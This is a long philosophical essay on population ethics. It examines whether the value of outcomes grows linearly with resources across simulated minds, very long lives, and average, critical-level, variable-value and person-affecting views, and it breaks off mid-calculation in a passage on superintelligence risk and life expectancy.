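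The economist Robin Hanson argues that the cost of a simulated brain would at first rise almost in proportion to its speed, and he explains why in *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*. A brain does a vast number of slow operations in parallel. Its nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, more than a million times as fast. A computer could therefore greatly speed up a simulated brain before signal speed became an obstacle. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed.

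Very slow minds also use more resources per year of experience. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but roughly the same amount of memory. Suppose that running a mind at human speed for one calendar year takes 1 unit of resources for memory and 9 for computing. Each experienced year then takes 10 units at human speed, 9.1 at ten times human speed and 19 at a tenth of human speed.

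As long as the computing power a mind needs is proportional to its speed, running it faster hardly changes the number of experienced years that a unit of resources can support. A thousand years at human speed take about as much computing as one calendar year at a thousand times human speed. The benefit of speed is that calendar time no longer limits the length of a life. A mind running 48 times as fast as a human could experience about 3,800 years in eighty calendar years.

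Near the technical limits, hardware costs rise faster than speed, so returns diminish. If cost were proportional to speed to the power 1.5, doubling the hardware budget would give only 59 per cent more experienced years per calendar year. At the maximum speed, more hardware would add none. The welfare of a fixed group of minds over a fixed amount of calendar time would then be concave in resources, as it is for humans with a fixed lifespan.

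The same hardware could run either one mind at a thousand times human speed or a thousand copies at human speed. Both give the same number of experienced years, but the fast mind lives all of them itself, and its successive years can easily differ from one another. It might be lonely among slower minds, however, because it would experience a four-second sentence as lasting more than an hour. The formula assumes that a year is equally good at any speed, and for that to hold, a fast mind would need companions and surroundings that kept pace with it.

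### Would anyone want 3,800 frugal years?

In the illustration, a year lived on $793 has a welfare of 1 and a year lived on $38,000 has a welfare of 4.87. Someone who accepts these figures and adds up welfare across years should, other things equal, prefer five years at just over $2 a day to one year as an average American, though many people would refuse that trade.

Some people would refuse because they think a year on $793 is worth much less than a fifth of the richer year. This is a disagreement about the neutral level, which is extrapolated from much higher incomes. If the neutral level were higher, lifetime welfare would still be linear in resources if years were freely available, but the best life would be shorter and richer.

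Other people may doubt that a life's value grows in proportion to its length, even when every year is good. Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. If twice as many remaining years were worth twice as much to them, they should be indifferent. Their refusal suggests that extra years have diminishing value to them, or that they dislike risk for its own sake.

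Bostrom models this with a curvature of 0.26, which is typical of research in health economics. Without discounting, the value of a life is then proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone would need about a 60 per cent chance of doubling their lifespan before risking death for it. A life of 1,400 years would be worth about 14 times as much as one of forty years, instead of 35 times. If this power applied to total lifetime welfare, doubling a person's budget would raise the value of the best life it could buy by 67 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for someone who must die at eighty.

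If this curve measures welfare and not just attitudes to risk, the total view has an awkward implication. Thirty-five successive lives of forty years would contain 35 units of welfare, while one life of 1,400 years would contain only 14. Someone maximising the total would prefer to replace people instead of keeping them alive, unless raising new people took enough resources to outweigh the difference. Total welfare could still be linear in resources, because it is always possible to add more people.

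A stronger claim, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that people have almost nothing to gain from living past about seventy. He suggests that this view confuses age with the illness, loneliness and lost abilities that often come with it now. In a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life past seventy can be valuable to the person living it, but it can't show whether the thousandth healthy year would be worth as much as the thirtieth.

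### Boredom

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would be intolerable. The title refers to a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos takes an elixir and remains 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened to her, and she becomes bored, indifferent and cold. She finally refuses to take the elixir again.

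Williams presents a dilemma. If a person's character stays the same, they will eventually run out of the projects that make them want to go on living. If their character changes enough that they keep finding new projects, they have less reason to look forward to that future, because it is no longer connected to anything they care about now.

John Martin Fischer replied that only some pleasures run out in this way. A person who climbs a mountain to overcome a fear of heights may see no point in doing it again. But people return to good meals, music and sex after a break and enjoy them as much as before, so a life with the right mix of these might stay enjoyable indefinitely.

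Technology might also remove boredom itself. Shulman and Bostrom describe boredom and tolerance as mechanisms that gradually reduce the pleasure of repeated experiences, and suggest that designers could weaken them in digital minds. They are more cautious about humans, because radically changing a person's psychology might destroy personal identity or other features that people value. This caution fits Williams's dilemma, since a human who wants to live for 3,800 years might have to become somebody quite different to enjoy it, while a new mind that never gets bored has lost nothing.

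Williams also thought that boredom could be an accurate response to a life with nothing left to engage with, in which case suppressing it would only hide the problem. A participant in the forum symposium mentioned a similar worry from Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, that people who could no longer feel bored might still run out of objectively interesting things.

Whether welfare stays nearly linear in resources depends on when boredom sets in. Williams's argument is about eternity, and he doesn't specify how many years are too many. If years beyond the 300th were worthless, the $3.04 million would be best spent at about $10,100 a year, giving a lifetime welfare of 1,064 instead of 3,835. Doubling the budget would then add only 208. If boredom began after a million years, it would not affect someone with that budget.

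### A century of ecstasy

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit imagines that the vast population of the Repugnant Conclusion never suffers but has only "muzak and potatoes" to enjoy. He also asks whether it would be better for a single person to have a century of ecstasy or to live forever with nothing better than muzak and potatoes.

If a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare of its years, a long enough drab life is better than a century of ecstasy. For example, if a year of ecstasy has a welfare of 10 and a drab year has 0.01, the century contains 1,000 units, and the drab life exceeds that total after 100,000 years. Parfit thinks the century would be better however long the drab life lasted, because the drab life lacks the best things in life and no quantity of minor pleasures makes up for them.

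This objection is stronger than the Repugnant Conclusion in one respect. The same person receives all the benefits, so the objection can't depend on a feeling that gains to some people don't compensate others.

Defenders of adding can reply with a series of small steps that starts from a century of ecstasy. Each step makes every year 10 per cent less good but doubles the length of the life, which seems to be an improvement. After 66 steps, the years are worth less than 0.01 each, and the life lasts about 7 × 10^21 years. Anyone who still prefers the century must say which step made things worse, or deny that a series of improvements always ends in something better.

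We can identify the step in a fairly natural way. Suppose a life of T years with a yearly welfare of q is worth q × T/(T + 1,000), so that length alone can never make it worth more than q. The first six steps are then improvements, but the seventh is not, because the life already lasts 6,400 years and doubling it adds less value than the fall in quality removes. This avoids the drab eternity without a sudden break between kinds of pleasure, but it also means that lifetime value levels off as resources grow.

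Another reply is that nobody can imagine 100,000 years, so intuitions about them are unreliable. This is probably true, but it applies equally to the intuition that very long lives are wonderful. As with the Repugnant Conclusion, a limited budget makes the case less relevant in practice, because the best plan with logarithmic welfare stays well above the drab level.

### Becoming someone else

Over thousands of years, people might forget their early lives and come to have completely different aims. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the direct psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves, such as shared memories, intentions and traits, and the overlapping chains these connections form. Direct connections weaken over time. If concern for the future should weaken with them, people have less reason to want a distant year of their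 own lives than to want next year.

Discounting future years can make lifetime value concave in resources even if each extra year costs the same. Suppose a person gives each year about 1 per cent less weight than the year before. The 3,800 frugal years are then worth 100 weighted units to the person choosing, while the eighty years at $38,000 are worth 268.

Neither is the best plan with these weights. The person should spend about $31,000 in the first year and gradually less after that, reaching $793 in year 367 and then dying. For a budget R, the value of this plan is

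(1/r) × ln(1 + rR/c*)

where r is the rate at which the connection fades. With the $3.04 million budget it comes to 367 weighted units. Doubling the budget adds only 68, so the value of resources to this person is roughly logarithmic again.

One reply is that the overlapping chain, in which each year connects closely with the next, may be enough for a person to care fully about every year. Many people care about their own old age in this way, despite knowing they will change. Memory aids or careful design could also keep a long-lived mind closer to its earlier self, though this would strengthen Williams's worry about a fixed character.

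The total view gives a year of life the same weight whoever lives it. If someone 2,000 years from now has nothing in common with the person who bought those years, that later self is in effect a new person, whose welfare counts as much as anyone else's. A fading connection to one's later self is therefore a good reason for a self-interested person to want fewer years, but it does not reduce total welfare.

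### Variety within a life

Even without boredom or fading memories, the value of a year may depend on what the other years contain. In Forethought's essay on the Saturation View, MacAskill asks whether you would rather spend an extremely long life endlessly reliving the best possible experience or having many different wonderful ones. He thinks most people would choose variety, even if they would never get bored of the repeated experience.

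If that is right, judging each year of a life separately and adding the results doesn't give the value of the whole life. MacAskill notes that rejecting such addition is much less controversial within a life than across different people's lives. People often care about how the parts of a life fit together, and may prefer a life that improves to one that declines even if both contain the same good moments.

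Someone who thinks welfare consists only of how each moment feels can reply that the preference for variety is a mistake, because the repeated experience is at least as good as the alternative at every moment and the person living through it never misses anything. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a preference that people keep even when they know exactly what each life would feel like. Someone who thinks welfare depends partly on getting what one wants has no reason to give up that preference.

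Wanting variety doesn't by itself make lifetime welfare concave in resources. If there are enough different good years to fill a 3,800-year life, lifetime welfare can grow almost in proportion to resources until new good years become scarce. But variety may cost money. Travel, education and new kinds of work are hard to afford on $793 a year, so a person who valued them would choose fewer years at a higher standard of living than the simple formula implies.

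## Which rankings of populations keep the total linear

Adding people, copies or years of life can raise total welfare almost in proportion to resources. Whether the outcome becomes better in the same proportion depends on how one ranks populations. The examples below use logarithmic welfare and a neutral level of 1.

### Views that add up lives

On the total view, the best use of an endowment R is worth R/(e × c0), so doubling the resources doubles the value. The main objection to this view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Defenders reply that the choice described in that conclusion can't arise in practice because resources are limited, or that no plausible ranking avoids the conclusion.

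On a critical-level view with a critical level of a, an outcome in which everyone has c units of resources is worth

R × (ln(c/c0) − a)/c

The value of the outcome is largest when ln(c/c0) = 1 + a, so the best c is c0 × e^(1+a) and the largest value is R/(c0 × e^(1+a)). Each person then has welfare 1 + a and adds 1 to the value of the outcome. A critical level therefore has the same effect as raising the neutral level from c0 to c0 × e^a.

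| Critical level | Best resources per person | Welfare of each | Best number of people | Value of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2 | 135 | 135 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 148 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

A higher critical level means fewer, richer people. Raising the critical level by 1 divides the slope by 2.72, but value stays proportional to the endowment in every row.

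Philosophers usually apply the critical level to a whole life, which makes longer lives a better use of resources than more lives. A critical level of 80 per life subtracts 1 from each year of an eighty-year life but only 0.1 from each year of an 800-year life. A unit of resources then yields 0.14 units of value with eighty-year lives and 0.33 with 800-year lives, which is close to the total view's 0.37. On the total view, it makes no difference whether $3.04 million supports one person for 3,835 years or 48 people for eighty years each. With a critical level of 80, the long life is worth 3,755 and the 48 short ones are worth nothing, because each short life has a lifetime welfare of exactly 80.

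The main objection to critical levels is that they imply the Sadistic Conclusion, which Greaves states as the claim that adding people with negative welfare is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare. If the critical level is 1, adding 100 people with welfare 0.5 lowers the value of the outcome by 50, while adding 10 people with welfare −2 lowers it by only 30.

A defender can choose a low critical level to make such cases milder. But then an enormous population with lives just above that level can be better than any smaller population with excellent lives, which is very close to the Repugnant Conclusion. With a high critical level, this seems less repugnant because lives just above it are quite good, but adding people with fairly good lives can then be worse than adding people who suffer. Greaves presents this as a dilemma for the view, and it's hard to see a level that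 avoids both problems.

One option is to leave some populations unranked. Suppose one population is better than another only if it has more total welfare above the critical level, for every critical level between 0 and 1. With 1,000 units of resources, we could support 368 people with a welfare of 1 or 135 people with a welfare of 2. At a critical level of 0, the larger population is better, by 368 to 271. At a critical level of 1, the smaller one is better, by 135 to 0. Neither is therefore better overall. Doubling the resources doubles all these totals, so they remain linear in resources, but there is no longer a single best way to use the resources.

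*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) calls a ranking additive if the value of an outcome is the sum of each life's contribution, and that contribution depends only on the life's own welfare. The total and critical-level views are additive, and so are views that give extra weight to the worse off by applying a concave function to each person's welfare. On any additive view, two copies of a society are worth exactly twice as much as one, so value stays linear in resources when extra resources can be used to make a second copy.

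### The average view

On the average view, if nobody else exists, the best population is a single person. Value is then concave in resources if the welfare of every possible life is.

MacAskill noted in the 2025 forum symposium that the average view becomes approximately linear if even one possible individual has welfare that is linear in resources. Someone could create that individual and give it everything. Suppose M people have ever lived, with a total welfare of S, and the new being's welfare is k × R. The average is then

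(S + k × R)/(M + 1)

Doubling the resources doubles the being's contribution to the average. Because human history includes about 100 billion people, each unit of resources changes the average very little, but a ranking depends only on relative sizes.

A mind would meet the condition if it could enjoy an unlimited number of years using the same amount of resources each year, or if its yearly welfare rose in proportion to its resources. MacAskill's remark therefore makes the average view's implications depend on the most extreme mind that anyone could build. The remark doesn't apply if boredom or fading memory limits the value of very long lives for every possible mind and yearly welfare always levels off.

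Many philosophers reject the average view because it implies that adding happy people can be wrong. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, discusses a case of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve, alone in the world, each have a lifetime welfare of 100. They could create a hundred people, each with a welfare of 99, at no loss to themselves. On the average view, creating them would be wrong because the average would fall to about 99.

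The average view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding someone whose life is worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. In an example from *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023), ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers the average to 9, whereas adding two people with a welfare of 1 lowers it to 8.5.

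Another objection is that whether a new child raises or lowers the average depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant to whether anyone should have a child. The philosopher Kalle Grill tries to avoid this by averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages. Climate economists often use similar sums, partly for convenience.

Grill's proposal would make value linear in how long humanity lasts but not in how many people live at once. If each period has one newborn and the number of periods can vary, the best plan gives each newborn 2.72 units, and doubling the endowment doubles the number of periods. If the number of periods is fixed, extra resources can only make each generation richer.

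Tarsney and colleagues object that the Egyptians would still matter to an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child, though the two peoples had no contact. They consider another problem decisive. Suppose two people born in the first period have welfare levels of 21 and 31, and one born in the second has 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add to 37. Now suppose the person with 21 is born in the second period instead, and all three people lose 1 unit. The averages become 30 and 15, which add to 45. The outcome is better on Grill's view even though everyone is worse off.

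### Variable-value views

Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983) starts from the idea that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many. Sider reports that Hurka compares this to how people go to great trouble to save the last few members of an endangered species because so few are left.

The usual formula for such a view, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng also discussed, multiplies average welfare Q by g(N), a function of the number of people N. For small populations, g is nearly a straight line, so the ranking resembles the total view. For very large populations, g is close to its ceiling and hardly changes, so only the average matters. The formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, as Greaves explains, because a population whose members all have a tiny welfare ε can never be worth more than ε times the ceiling.

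A simple choice for g shows what happens to the value of resources:

g(N) = K × N/(N + K)

The ceiling is K, and a population of K people reaches half of it. With logarithmic welfare, the best plan gives each person a welfare of 1 + N/K, so the value of the outcome equals N. The table uses K = 1,000.

| Endowment | Best number of people | Welfare of each | Value | Value on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
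| 100 | 36 | 1.04 | 36 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 278 | 1.28 | 278 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 1,157 | 2.16 | 1,157 | 3,679 |
| 1 million | 4,421 | 5.42 | 4,421 | 368,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,467 | 11.47 | 10,467 | 368 million |

Value is almost linear in resources while the best population is far below K. Beyond that point, more and more of the endowment goes into making lives richer, and value grows roughly with the logarithm of resources. Value has no ceiling here because the logarithm is unbounded, but if individual welfare could never exceed 1, value could never exceed 1,000.

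Hurka's view implies that adding a happy person whose welfare is below the average can make the world worse. Hurka accepts this, but the philosopher James Hudson thinks it refutes the view. In Hudson's example, as Sider presents it, someone creates a hermit who has a good life and never affects anyone else. The view implies that creating the hermit is wrong if the ancient Egyptians lived splendidly and right if they lived miserably. Hudson concludes that every compromise between the total and average views fails for the same reason.

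Sider shows that this conclusion is too strong by constructing a compromise view in which adding a happy person always makes the world better. It ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, divides the second's by a number r slightly above 1, the third's by r², and so on. With r = 1.01, even an infinite population at one level of welfare is worth no more than 101 times one person's welfare.

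Sider doesn't recommend this view, because it favours the better off. In Greaves's example, Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20. Moving 40 units from Jim to Bob would make them equal, but with r = 1.01 it would lower the value of the outcome from 119.8 to 119.4. So the escape from Hudson's objection requires accepting that equalising welfare can make an outcome worse even when total welfare stays the same, which almost nobody believes.

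Choosing K is also difficult. With the formula above, adding someone makes the world better only if that person's welfare exceeds Q × N/(N + K). Suppose history will contain a quadrillion people whose lives are, on average, twice as good as a very good life today. Many people would still think that adding one more life as good as a very good life today would not make history worse. The formula implies this only if K is at least a quadrillion.

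But with K that large, the view hardly differs from the total view in the cases that motivated it. Suppose one population has ten billion people with excellent lives, and a larger one has people with 1 per cent as much welfare each. The total view ranks the larger population higher once it exceeds a trillion people, and this view does so once it exceeds about 1.001 trillion. Critics of variable-value views conclude that these views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only for populations so large that the difference from the total view is hardly reassuring. Defenders could instead accept that lives that are very good by today's standards would make a splendid enough history worse, or hold that extra welfare for people who are already very well off adds less and less to the value of an outcome.

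### Why a large background restores linearity

So far, the average and variable-value views have been applied to populations considered alone. But any real choice leaves a background population unaffected. If that population is large enough, both views become nearly linear.

The average case takes only a few steps. Suppose the background contains B people with an average welfare of m, and someone adds N people with a welfare of u. The new average is

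(B × m + N × u)/(B + N) = m + N × (u − m)/(B + N)

While N is small beside B, the denominator is almost exactly B, and the gain is about

N × (u − m)/B

This is the value of the new people on a critical-level view with critical level m, divided by a constant. If the background's average welfare is 0, the average view therefore ranks small additions as the total view does. If the background is well off, the average view behaves like a critical-level view with a high critical level, so the best plan is to add fewer, richer people.

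Tarsney and Thomas prove that if the critical-level view ranks one of two fixed-size options above the other, the average view ranks them the same way once the background population is large enough. They also give the size required. In the earlier example, 320 units could support ten people with a welfare of 3.47 each or a hundred with 1.16 each. With no background population, the ten have the higher average. If the background population has zero welfare, their theorem implies that adding the hundred gives the higher average once the background exceeds 28.2 people. With 28 people in the background, average welfare is 0.912 after adding the ten and 0.909 after adding the hundred. With 29, the averages are 0.889 and 0.902.

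Their second theorem shows that variable-value views also come to agree with a critical-level view. A large background population has already brought g close to its ceiling, so adding people barely changes g. The added people then matter mainly through their effect on the average, which again works like a critical level. But no single background size is large enough for all variable-value views, because g can stay nearly straight up to any population size.

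Tarsney and Thomas extend the result to views that subtract a penalty for inequality. When the background population is large and its distribution of welfare stays fixed, many of these views rank additions to it the same way some additive view does, usually one that gives extra weight to the worse off.

Tarsney and Thomas also find an exception, an egalitarian view that multiplies the welfare of the worst-off person by a number β below 1, that of the next by β², and so on up to the best off. Suppose a very large number of people already have a welfare of 100. Adding two people with 99 is then better than adding one with 98 and one with 1,000, because the person with 1,000 ranks after everyone with 100 and so gets almost no weight. On this view, adding excellent lives can make the world worse merely because enough slightly better lives already exist, and they call one version of this implication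 crazy.

### Where the linearity fades

A background population keeps value linear only while the added population is much smaller. This table shows how the gain in average welfare changes as more people are added, if the new people's average welfare stays the same.

| New people as a multiple of the background | Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | Gain as a share of the linear prediction |
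|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Someone using the resources well would make lives richer as adding people mattered less. If the background has zero welfare, the average equals the variable-value formula above divided by K, where K is the size of the background. With a background of 1,000 people, value is therefore almost linear up to a few hundred units of resources and roughly logarithmic after a few thousand, as in the earlier table.

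The size of the real background therefore matters a great deal. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, but Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background should also include animals. They estimate that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs went extinct 66 million years ago. If a tenth of them died each year, which is a low estimate, at least 6.6 × 10^17 wild mammals have lived since then. Counting all vertebrates over the past 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10^20.

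A mouse may deserve less weight than a human in a measure of population size. Tarsney and Thomas reply that counting each mammal as a fiftieth of a person still leaves the equivalent of about 10^16 people. Weighting by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces the figure to about 10^13, a thousand times the number of humans alive today. The linear result still holds under these adjustments for choices that affect only a few generations. The adjustments could matter for choices about the whole future, which would contain 10^17 people if ten billion lived at a time, for a century each, over the next billion years.

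Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the difference with the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent such a future. They suppose that ten billion people are alive now with an average welfare of 1, and that 10^17 future people would have a welfare of 2. The background population has an average welfare of 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. The table converts their results into how much average welfare people alive now should be willing to give up to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

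| View | Size of background | Justified sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 0.000000002 |
| Average | 10^13 | 0.000004 |
| Average | 10^20 | 0.02 |
| Critical-level, with a critical level of 0 | any | 0.02 |

Doubling the future population would almost double the justified sacrifice with a background of 10^20, but would hardly change it with a background of 10^13, because the future population is already far larger than that.

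Earth's past is a very small background compared with the largest estimates of the future. Suppose there are enough resources for Bostrom's 10^52 lives at the total view's best level, and the background is 5 × 10^20 vertebrates with an average welfare of 0. The linear formula predicts that the average would rise by 2 × 10^31. The best plan on the average view would raise it by only about 68, by giving roughly 3 × 10^22 people far more resources each.

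Life elsewhere could provide a much larger background population. The part of the universe that humans could ever reach contains about 20 billion galaxies, and measurements of the curvature of space suggest that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large. If civilisations are common and spread evenly, more than 99 per cent of them are beyond our reach. The average view would then be linear to within about 1 per cent, however much humanity grew within the region it can reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this argument than in their estimate for past animals, because nobody knows whether other civilisations exist.

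The average welfare of the background population is even more uncertain. If the background consists mainly of small animals that die young, the average is probably close to zero and may be negative. If it is negative, adding lives slightly worse than nothing could improve the world. If advanced civilisations dominate the background, the average could be very high or very low.

### Can decision-makers ignore the background?

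Someone who likes the average view but not its dependence on prehistoric fish could apply it only to beings that a decision-maker's actions could affect. Tarsney and Thomas think this abandons the main attraction of judging acts by their consequences, the idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better.

They also show that people who follow such a rule can work against each other. Suppose Anna can create either a person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or a person with −1, who will be born after he chooses. Ben will then create either three people with a welfare of 5 or one with 6. If Anna creates the person with 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one with 6, so the overall average is 3. If Anna creates the person with −1, Ben has to include that person in his average, which is then higher if he creates the three, and the overall average is 3.5.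 Anna therefore creates the person with −1. Both would have preferred the person with 0 followed by the three with 5, but under his rule Ben would not create the three in that case.

Even with this restriction, a background population remains, because most choices made today will hardly change how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century. This background includes at least 10^12 mammals, or 10^14 vertebrates.

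Dependence on the background population causes problems for non-additive views. Many people adopt the average view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but if the background population is large enough and has zero welfare, the view still implies that adding enough barely good lives is better than adding any given number of excellent ones. If the background population is well off, the average view can imply that adding enough barely good lives is worse than adding people in agony. An additive view has only one of these two problems.

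Someone could also create a background population to manipulate average utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who want the average utilitarians of the Milky Way to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with welfare close to zero and send proof that they had done so. The average utilitarians would then have to act almost like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty reason to reject the average view, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

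*Population ethics in an infinite universe* argues that, according to widely accepted theories in cosmology, the population of the universe is probably infinite, which makes the usual trade-off between numbers and quality of life meaningless. It favours views based on average utility across space and time, but a finite gain makes no difference to an average over an infinite region. Tarsney and Thomas suggest comparing two infinite worlds that differ only in a finite part by applying the matching additive view to that part. This would keep value linear, but it still requires specifying the average welfare of the infinite background population.

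### A ceiling on value

Some people reject linearity without adopting any of these formulas, because they think a good enough world has little room for improvement. MacAskill describes a society he calls "Common-sense Eutopia", in which a very large population lives extremely well within the solar system, with no war, a restored natural world and complete scientific knowledge. The society lasts about five billion years, until the Sun's red giant phase ends.

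Humanity could in principle affect about 10^22 stars. If value is linear in resources, a society limited to the solar system therefore has less than 1/10^22 of the value that humanity could achieve. MacAskill finds this contrary to his common-sense moral intuitions. He suggests that anyone who believes in an upper bound on value because of such intuitions should think the solar-system society is already more than halfway to it.

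Suppose value is x/(x + 1), where x is a civilisation's size divided by that of the solar-system society. The solar-system society then has a value of 0.5. A civilisation a hundred times as large has a value of 0.99, so all the remaining stars together add less than 0.01.

The linear and bounded views disagree more sharply about gambles. MacAskill considers a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a society like the solar-system one, but twenty times as large. If value is linear, the gamble is worth twice as much as the solar-system society for certain. Under the bounded formula, the gamble is worth 0.095 and the certain society 0.5. Choosing the gamble seems wrong to MacAskill, though he also finds views on which value diminishes deeply problematic.

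A more technical argument for a ceiling comes from decision theory. MacAskill points out that the utility function must be bounded if we extend the standard axioms of expected utility in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. But the bound could be so high that value would stay almost linear in resources across every star within reach, so this argument gives little support to the claim about the solar system.

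One obvious objection to a ceiling is that any particular level looks arbitrary. It would be odd if a trillion happy people were wonderful and the next trillion, who enjoy their lives just as much, added almost nothing. Someone who believes in a ceiling can deny that the value of a world is the sum of what its inhabitants enjoy, but must then explain what else it depends on. The Saturation View offers an explanation based on variety, and puts the ceiling far above the value the solar system could support.

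A low ceiling also makes enormous losses look trivial. With the formula above, a civilisation of a million solar-system societies has a value of 0.999999. A disaster that prevented half of those societies from ever existing would lower the value by only a millionth, even though the lost happiness would be 500,000 times the total in Common-sense Eutopia.

The common-sense position also depends on who else exists. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and distant civilisations already contain a hundred times as much welfare as the solar-system society, creating that society raises total value by only about 0.0001. Creating two such societies raises it by almost exactly twice as much. The intuition that a good solar system gets us most of the way to the ceiling is therefore correct only if the rest of the universe is nearly empty, or if what happens elsewhere doesn't count. Otherwise,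 total value rises almost linearly with additions on the scale of a solar system, even with a ceiling.

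## Views that count only people who exist anyway

On the total view, an endowment that supports twice as many happy people does twice as much good. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this idea in 1973, writing that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Greaves). If this is right, using resources to create new people or digital minds, however happy, adds no value, but using them to extend the lives of people who already exist still does.

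### Why creating happy people might not matter

When a couple has a happy child, the world contains more happiness, but the birth in itself makes nobody better off. Existing is not better for the child than never existing, because someone who never exists has no level of welfare. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, argues that a theory which favours the birth treats people as containers for happiness, because it counts more happiness in the world as an improvement whether or not anyone's life goes better as a result.

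In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Frick (2014) compares creating people to making promises. We have a reason not to make a promise we can't keep, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it. Frick thinks reasons to benefit people work the same way, because they depend on there being a person to benefit.

Everyday judgements seem to fit the view that only people who exist anyway count. Frick quotes the philosopher John Broome, who points out that safer roads save people who will go on to have descendants. The descendants' total welfare will usually be far greater than that of the people saved, yet nobody includes it when judging road safety.

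Broome nevertheless argues against neutrality. If adding a person always left the world exactly as good as before, a world with an extra person at welfare 5 would be as good as a world without that person, and so would a world where the same person had welfare 100. The two larger worlds would then be equally good, which is absurd because the second is much better for that person and worse for nobody.

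One response is to compare only populations of the same size, and Bader defends a view of this kind. Greaves objects that, on such a view, adding one person doesn't make things worse even if it turns everyone else's life from bliss to hell. The view also doesn't settle whether an endowment should support ten people or a hundred.

The comparison with promises has critics too. *Good lives and un/conditional value* (2015) calls the resulting view bleak, because good lives would have no real value and would only carry a risk of going badly. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies fail, and that acting for people's sake doesn't rule out having a reason to create them.

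### Strict, weighted and asymmetric versions

Strict person-affecting views give newcomers no weight. Presentism counts only people who exist at the time of the choice or existed before it, while necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose.

On a weighted view, the welfare of newcomers counts, but less than that of existing people. Frick mentions a weak view of this kind, on which we have some reason to create a happy life but a much stronger reason to give an equal benefit to someone who already exists, for example by extending their life.

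The table applies these views to ten existing people. Welfare is logarithmic in resources, the neutral level is 1 unit a year, and welfare adds up across years.

| Endowment | Strict view, 80-year lives | Newcomers count a tenth, 80-year lives | Strict view, lives of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,842 | 1,842 | 2,943 |
| 80,000 | 3,684 | 4,785 | 29,430 |
| 800,000 | 5,526 | 31,272 | 294,304 |

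If nobody can live past eighty, value is logarithmic in resources on the strict view. The same is true on the weighted view until the endowment reaches about 21,700 units. At that point each of the ten people has 27 units a year, and any further unit does more good if it goes to supporting newcomers. Value is linear from there on, with a slope one tenth as steep as on the total view.

If lives can be of any length, the strict view gives the same figures as the total view, but all the extra years must go to the original ten people. With the largest endowment, each of them would live for about 29,000 years.

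Frick also describes a version on which creating a life is neutral up to some level of lifetime welfare and good above it. A digital mind that lived happily for thousands of years might well exceed any level set with human lives in mind. Creating such minds would then be good, even though creating ordinary humans would be neutral.

Few people are neutral about creating lives of pure suffering. Frick defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a life just because it would be happy.

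The asymmetry is hard to apply when nobody knows how a life will go. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) describes a case in which Eve's welfare will be 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. If possible bad outcomes count against creating her and possible good ones count for nothing, creating her is wrong. By the same reasoning, a plan to create a billion minds, all happy except one in a million, has a thousand miserable lives counting against it and nothing in its favour, and doubling the resources would make it twice as bad.

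Thomas considers this an unwanted form of opposition to having children, and suggests looking at each new person's expected welfare instead. Creating the billion minds would then be permissible but not required, however many resources were available.

Shulman and Bostrom describe another asymmetric view, on which we needn't fill the future with happiness but must make sure that its total welfare isn't negative. Suppose a thousand people will each have a welfare of −50 whatever we do. The first thousand new lives with a welfare of 50 would be valuable because they offset the suffering, and any more would add nothing. Value would rise linearly with resources until total welfare reached zero, and stay flat after that.

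### More years, faster minds and copies

An extra good year for an existing person has value under every version of these views that gives weight to that person's welfare. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same is true of running an existing digital mind faster, because that mind gets the additional experience.

Longevity can make the stakes very high even for a view that ignores future people. Bostrom considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, that might kill everyone but would otherwise raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the risk of death is x, launching it raises life expectancy when

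(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

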